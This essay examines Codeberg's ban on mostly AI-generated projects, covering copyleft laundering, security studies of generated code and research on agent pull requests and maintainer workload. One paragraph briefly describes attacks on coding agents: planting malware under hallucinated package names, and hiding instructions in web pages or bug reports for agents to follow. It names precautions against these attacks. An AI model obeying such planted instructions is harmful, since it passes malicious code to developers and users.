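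Programmers have long had an accepted way to replace a protected program, called a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Pilgrim argued that the rewrite didn't qualify because the people behind it knew the old code well. Blanchard admitted knowing it, but replied that what matters is whether the new code copies the old, and reported that a plagiarism checker had found hardly any similarity.

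An LLM complicates both arguments. The model may have learned from chardet's public code, in which case the second team had seen the original after all. But learning from code doesn't mean copying it, and low similarity is relevant evidence. A court would have three main options:

| Finding about the new code | Consequence for the licence |
|---|---|
| It copies protected parts of the old library | The LGPL still applies, and the switch to MIT was invalid |
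| It is independent, and a person contributed enough creative work | The MIT licence is valid |
| It is independent, but no person counts as its author | Nobody owns it, so even the MIT licence's conditions have no force |

The last two results would both let companies use the new library without sharing their changes, which worries people who value copyleft, whatever they think of chardet. In *Is it free software?*, farnz (2026), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, pointed to OpenWrt, free software for home routers that exists because a manufacturer had used Linux and the GPL obliged it to publish its source code. farnz argued that a manufacturer that could generate an entire router system would no longer have to publish anything. farnz also expected large copyright holders to strike deals with AI companies, while free-software authors would have to find and sue infringers on their own.

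Another commenter there was less alarmed, arguing that taking an algorithm from Linux was never an infringement and that most programs repeat what earlier ones did. The commenter is right about the law, but rewriting a large program used to take so much work that many companies preferred to follow the licence, and agents greatly reduce that work.

Codeberg's clause does little to stop the laundering of copyleft code. A company that launders such code for a closed product will not publish the result on Codeberg, and it can still download the original from there. The clause also allows a mostly hand-written program to include a laundered module. Under Codeberg's informal guidelines, chardet itself would have a good chance of staying, because it has many users and long predates LLMs. A rule against generated rewrites that drop a copyleft licence without the original authors' consent would also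 be a hosting rule, and it would fit the complaint much better.

### Careless mistakes in generated code

The clause's security reason covers two dangers. A program can contain a mistake that an attacker exploits, such as putting whatever a visitor types into a login form straight into a database command. Or its author can make it harmful on purpose, for example by having it send passwords to a stranger. Borisov read the clause as a warning about "harmful or malicious code", which covers both dangers.

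There is good evidence that LLMs have made many security mistakes. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. The rate was highest for Java, at over 70%. However, Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, picked tasks in which they were likely, and no human programmers took the same test.

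*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by human programmers and by three models, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The generated code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more high-risk vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that make a program hard to maintain. The study supports Codeberg's security argument for those three models, although the samples were isolated pieces of code that nobody had tested or corrected as part of a project.

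*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, came closer to how developers work now. The researchers gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. The low security figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the requests. In every case, human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so their first attempts had failed the same security tests.

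Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, and one of the newer models changed Browne's mind about a ban. Critics can reply that a current agent may well write safer code than an inexperienced programmer, whose projects Codeberg accepts without a security check. Even SourceHut conceded that LLMs also find security bugs, so a developer can ask an agent to check its own work. The older results don't settle how safe generated projects are today, and they become less relevant with each new model.

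The argument for the "mostly" threshold is stronger if it rests on how developers behave instead of on the models. An agent can write 10,000 lines in a day. Someone who reads 300 lines an hour needs about 33 hours to check them, and many developers won't bother. A high share of generated code is therefore a rough sign that nobody has read the program. But if the problem is a lack of review, the clause also excludes projects that don't have it, because it makes no exception for a developer who spends the 33 hours.

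The share of generated code also doesn't show where that code is. A 10,000-line program with 200 generated lines would easily comply with the ban, but if those lines handle passwords and nobody has read them, they can endanger every user. A puzzle game that never connects to the internet is much less dangerous, even if an agent wrote all of it.

### Deliberately harmful code

Malicious software needs a different defence, because its author knows what it does and a request for careful review will not stop them. In the best-known recent attack on free software, a human contributor to the compression tool xz spent about two years gaining the trust of its overworked maintainer, then hid a back door in versions released in early 2024. Xz had a long history and many users, so by Codeberg's informal guidelines it was the kind of project that moderators would leave alone.

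Agents create some new openings for attackers. A model may invent the name of a software package, and an attacker who guesses the name can register it and fill the package with malware. A developer who runs the agent's code without checking it then installs the malware. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or bug report, hoping an agent will follow them. In both cases, a well-meaning person can unknowingly publish harmful code. The clause's remark about missing safeguards probably refers to this risk.

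These attacks rely on carelessness, so developers can guard against them with ordinary precautions. They can check every new package before installing it, limit what an agent may do on their computers, and read the changes. A single bad package is enough for an attack, whether the agent wrote a tenth of the project or all of it. Codeberg's older rule against harmful code already lets moderators remove malware, regardless of who or what wrote it.

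Codeberg's own guidelines give little weight to either of the clause's reasons. They contain no criteria for a project's licence, scans for copied code or human review. An owner could therefore address both objections by scanning and reviewing every line and still have no assurance that the project can stay.

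## What AI coding tools do to open-source collaboration

Codeberg's central claim in its July announcement was that generated software makes collaboration harder and less rewarding until people stop collaborating, which is why its informal guidelines favour projects with a community. Researchers have begun to measure parts of this cycle, mostly on GitHub, and their results support some steps much better than others.

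### What each step predicts

Codeberg's concern is that someone who needs, say, a program that sorts photos by date will now generate one instead of helping to improve an existing one. In its account, many small decisions like this add up:

1. New programs become cheap, so more people publish their own. The number of new repositories should rise.
2. Fewer people join an existing project. The number of contributors per project should fall.
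3. People who still contribute send generated changes, which take little time to make and a lot to check. Review work should rise.
4. Agents write from scratch what a shared library (ready-made code for other programs to build on) already does. Reuse should fall.
5. Maintainers get less out of reviewing and turn outsiders away, which gives the next person another reason to generate a private tool.

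The first prediction has come true. The number of new GitHub repositories roughly doubled between 2025 and the peak in spring 2026. But unread code was normal long before coding agents. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites an older count of about 125 million GitHub repositories, of which only 10.3 million, or 8%, had ever received a star, the site's form of bookmark.

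Evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Robbes and colleagues found that new projects, in which agents are most common, generally have fewer contributors than older ones. However, the new projects were at most seven months old, so they had had little time to attract contributors. The sample also excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, and therefore most of the "ghost projects" that Codeberg complained about. Still, one developer in the sample had 110 agent-assisted projects, more than Microsoft had.

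### An economic model of vibe coding

Posch wrote in July that recent studies support Codeberg's fears, and linked to an earlier Hackaday article, "How vibe coding is killing open source", about the paper by Koren and colleagues. The paper is mainly a mathematical model of what would happen under certain assumptions.

In the model, a developer spends resources building a software package without knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to share it, which takes more resources for documentation and upkeep. The developer benefits from sharing when users read the documentation, report bugs, offer work or spread the developer's reputation. Each user picks a package and then uses it either directly or through an AI agent.

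Agents encourage developers by making software easier to build. But someone who uses a package through an agent never visits its website, so the developer gets nothing from that user. If *v* is the share of use that goes through agents, the average reward per user falls to (1 − *v*) times its former level. The table shows the result for *v* = 70%, calculated from the paper's formulas and preferred values.

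| Quantity in the model | Change when agents handle 70% of use |
|---|---|
| Reward per user | −70% (assumed) |
| Packages that developers build | −74% |
| Packages that developers share | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | −5% |
| Total benefit to users | −36% |

The lost reward outweighs the savings because agents cut the cost of development by only about 12%. The number of developers would shrink if the reward fell by more than about 11%. If AI users contributed nothing, keeping as many developers as before would require at least 84% of their income to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts.

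The outcome depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. Koren and colleagues also modeled a case in which developers use agents but the users of their packages still deal with them directly. In that case, developers build more packages, the average quality rises, and the number of shared packages stays the same. Many volunteers write software because they need it or enjoy it, so losing website visitors may not discourage them much. Some of the model's numbers are rough. Nobody had measured how readily users switch between free packages, so the economists borrowed an estimate from video games.

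They did have some evidence that use of open-source software can grow without a matching rise in engagement. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing websites, said its downloads kept rising while visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and its revenue fell by close to 80%. In the team's later experiments with six coding models, described in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers.

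This is bad news for maintainers who earn a living from their projects, but it supports a different argument from Codeberg's. Every package in the model has a single developer, so the model can't show what happens to collaboration. The agents in the model also assemble programs from shared packages, whereas Codeberg says people who use LLMs tend to write code from scratch. Rising downloads count against the fourth prediction, at least for popular libraries. Less popular ones may still lose users, either because LLMs don't recommend them or because an agent can replace them with 50 lines of new code.

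### Pull requests that agents write

The third prediction is about review work. Much of the research on it uses one dataset, which *AIDev* (2026) describes as 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories. The data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), so they show how maintainers responded to agents that are now more than a year old.

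Maintainers accepted most of these changes. In repositories with at least 500 stars, they merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only pull requests that someone else had reviewed or commented on, and found merge rates of 62% for Devin, 68% for GitHub Copilot and 75% for Cursor.

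Maintainers merged agents' pull requests less often than human ones in two comparisons that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises. The first compared agents and people in the same popular repositories. The second compared pull requests that the same developers made with and without Claude Code, which is fairer because it separates the effect of the tool from the skill of the person. Common reasons for failure included duplicated work, failing tests, and reviewers who stopped responding.

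An acceptance rate doesn't show how much work a reviewer did. In a subset of popular repositories, only 39.7% of agent pull requests received a review or comment from another account, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged AI-co-authored changes faster than others, with minimal feedback. These changes may have been easy to check, or maintainers may have merged them without checking carefully. Both results suggest that reviewers don't spend hours on every generated change, though a few terrible ones could take more time than many good ones.

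A bigger problem with using these figures to test Codeberg's claim is that some developers may be approving their own agents' work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who started them, and that developer may own the project. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that one person usually oversees an agent's pull requests. A researcher told Help Net Security that this was true even in small teams with more than 30 such pull requests (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026). Developers who approve their own agents' work raise the acceptance rate without imposing on anyone, so the pooled figures are weak evidence of how maintainers fare when strangers send them generated code.

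### Contributors before and after a project adopts AI

Other researchers studied whether people gradually leave projects that adopt coding agents. They compared changes in these projects with changes over the same period in similar projects that had not adopted one. This method is stronger than a before-and-after count, but the study is still observational because the researchers did not randomly assign agents to projects.

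*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. The number of human contributors did not change significantly after repositories adopted AI coding tools, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points. Reviews became about 5% deeper, which suggests that some work moved from writing code to checking it.

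Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, counted newcomers instead of measuring their share, and found no significant decline in their number across 603 projects that had adopted an agent. Newcomers also stayed as long as before. The code became somewhat harder to follow, by about 11% on one measure for Python, but this didn't seem to deter newcomers.

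The two results are compatible. If newcomers make 20 of a project's 100 contributions and regular members use agents to add another 25, the newcomers' share falls from 20% to 16% even though none of them has left. They may get less attention in a busier project, but that is a milder problem than the one Codeberg described.

However, this kind of comparison could miss the effect that worries Codeberg most. If people everywhere began to generate private tools and every project lost a fifth of its newcomers, the comparison would show no difference between projects that use agents and those that don't. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to follow people who once contributed to shared projects and see whether they stopped after they began using agents.

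There is better evidence that AI shifts work onto experienced maintainers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) used the limited release of GitHub Copilot in 2021 as a natural experiment. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages at first, so the study compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. That version of Copilot only completed code as a person typed, and the projects belonged to a company, so the percentages may not apply to today's coding agents or to volunteer projects. But the pattern matches what many maintainers now report.

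Using AI to review pull requests may not reduce the burden on maintainers. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that began using GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Pull requests and review work rose sharply at first. Later, people contributed less, while automated accounts kept sending more pull requests. Maintainers handled people's pull requests faster than before but took longer over the automated ones. Most of these accounts were simple programs for routine updates, and LLM agents sent only 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study is better evidence about AI reviewers than about AI-generated code.

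Collaboration can also grow alongside heavy use of AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two fast-growing programs for running LLMs. Participation and discussion both increased, and people wrote 80 to 85% of the additional comments. The study has no comparison group, and demand for AI software was booming, so it can't establish that AI tools caused the growth.

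### Why reviewing becomes less rewarding

A reviewer who corrects a beginner's code may be training a future colleague, a benefit the statistics don't capture. When the free game engine project Godot announced stricter rules, it said that this prospect makes tedious reviewing feel worthwhile, and that feedback "absorbed by a machine" is much harder to justify (Godot, 2026). The project already had too few qualified reviewers, and generated pull requests added to the backlog. In February, Rémi Verschelde, one of its main maintainers, had called these pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*.

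Part of the complaint is that AI-generated contributions can take much less effort to produce than to review. *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* (2025), a blog post by a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, contrasts a contributor who spends a few minutes on prompts with an engineer who needs hours or days to understand the result. The maintainer proposed that contributors label prototypes clearly and send for review only changes that meet the project's guidelines. In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up so much of its maintainers' time.

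These accounts come from people with a reason to speak up, and they don't establish how common the problem is. Outlook Respawn's *Godot draws clear line on AI assisted contributions* reports that contributors disclosed AI use in only 1.27% of the changes Godot merged in recent releases. That figure leaves out undisclosed use and every rejected pull request, so it is a poor measure of the reviewers' workload. Still, people from several independent projects describe the same loss of motivation, which is the best support for Codeberg's claim that collaboration is becoming less rewarding.

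### Useful reports and conditional acceptance

AI tools also do work that maintainers want. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, whose project had suffered from false reports, said AI was "much better at finding the problems" than at fixing them. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source libraries during internal testing at Anthropic, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. Even accurate reports add to maintainers' work because someone has to fix the flaws, but the fixes make users safer. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a draft policy for the 3D program Blender, suggests that AI checks could also reduce reviewers' work, but warns that reviewers may end up talking to an AI "through a game of telephone".

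Most projects that have written rules about AI accept it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from popular GitHub repositories and other well-known projects:

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Require a person to understand, review or test the work | 67.3% |
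| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Forbid AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

Many projects therefore welcome AI-generated code, but their maintainers want to talk to a person. Some also protect beginners' chance to learn, which Godot's maintainers worry about. In two of the policy changes that Hora and colleagues tracked, maintainers banned AI from easy tasks that come with instructions, where beginners would normally start.

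The survey found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories it searched, and these tend to be large projects with hundreds of contributors. A small project with one maintainer may ignore pull requests without writing a policy. The survey also records what projects ask of contributors, who may not comply. But compared with an earlier, smaller survey by the same researchers, which found 78% of policies permissive, it shows no sign that established projects are turning against AI.

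AI also lets more people take part. About two thirds of the AI-co-authored pull requests in *On Autopilot?* came from people who did not already own any of the project's code. Some were surely experienced programmers new to that project, so this is only indirect evidence about beginners. Someone who has never programmed can now build and share a tool for a choir or a sports club, and the tool has value even if no other developer ever works on it.

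### Contributions and hosted projects

Most of this evidence concerns changes to shared projects, while the AI clause concerns what people keep in their own repositories. The two cause different problems:

| | Generated change to someone else's project | Generated project in one's own repository |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to deal with it | The maintainers, who must review or reject it | Nobody, unless they choose to use it |
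| What it costs others | Reviewers' time and motivation | Storage and build time, plus clutter in searches |
| Who can refuse it | The project | The host |
| Effect of Codeberg's AI clause | None, unless the project becomes mostly generated | The project breaks the terms |

A hosting ban also can't make people collaborate. If Codeberg refuses to host the generated photo program, its author still has no reason to join the older project. The program either goes to GitHub or stays on a private computer, where nobody else can reuse or improve it.

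The best remaining argument that the clause helps collaboration is that it could reduce clutter in Codeberg's own search results. A visitor who finds ten abandoned photo programs before the maintained one may give up and generate another. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and a host could also rank neglected projects lower without removing them.

The clause can exclude the kind of collaboration Codeberg wants. PicoClaw, one of the projects in the survey by Hora and colleagues, describes itself as "substantially developed with AI assistance" and requires every contributor to state whether AI wrote all of a change, most of it, or little to none. If AI wrote most of PicoClaw, the project would break the clause even though outsiders help develop it. As with Ronacher's Pi, Codeberg's guidelines don't make clear whether it could stay.

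### Rules where the review work falls

Individual projects can respond more precisely. Under Godot's new policy, people with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Godot bans autonomous agents and vibe coding, limits AI to minor help such as code completion, and requires contributors to disclose it. Contributors may use machine translation but must write their own messages. The limit on new contributors is especially useful because maintainers can enforce it without working out whether a person or AI wrote the code.

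The Linux distribution Gentoo went further in 2024 and banned all AI contributions, citing copyright, quality and ethics, as *AI Slopageddon* (2026) recounts. A volunteer project can reasonably do this even if most others don't, since its own members do the reviewing. But the project may turn away a good fix, and honest contributors may come under suspicion.

In the Godot forum discussion *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, several people wanted similar rules for the engine's asset store. One had noticed many LLM-made add-ons there, and another proposed a separate section for AI work. Unwanted add-ons are much easier to ignore than unwanted pull requests, so labels or a separate section may be enough for the store even if the engine needs a strict rule.

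Forges can support such policies without judging whole projects. *OSS Is Going Just Great* records that in February 2026 GitHub was considering a "kill switch" for pull requests, and the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which people vouch for contributors they trust. Codeberg informally warns users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them, and it could prohibit the practice in its Terms of Use. That would protect reviewers more directly than the AI clause does, because Gentoo and similar projects could ask Codeberg to act against a persistent offender, even one whose own repositories contain no generated code.
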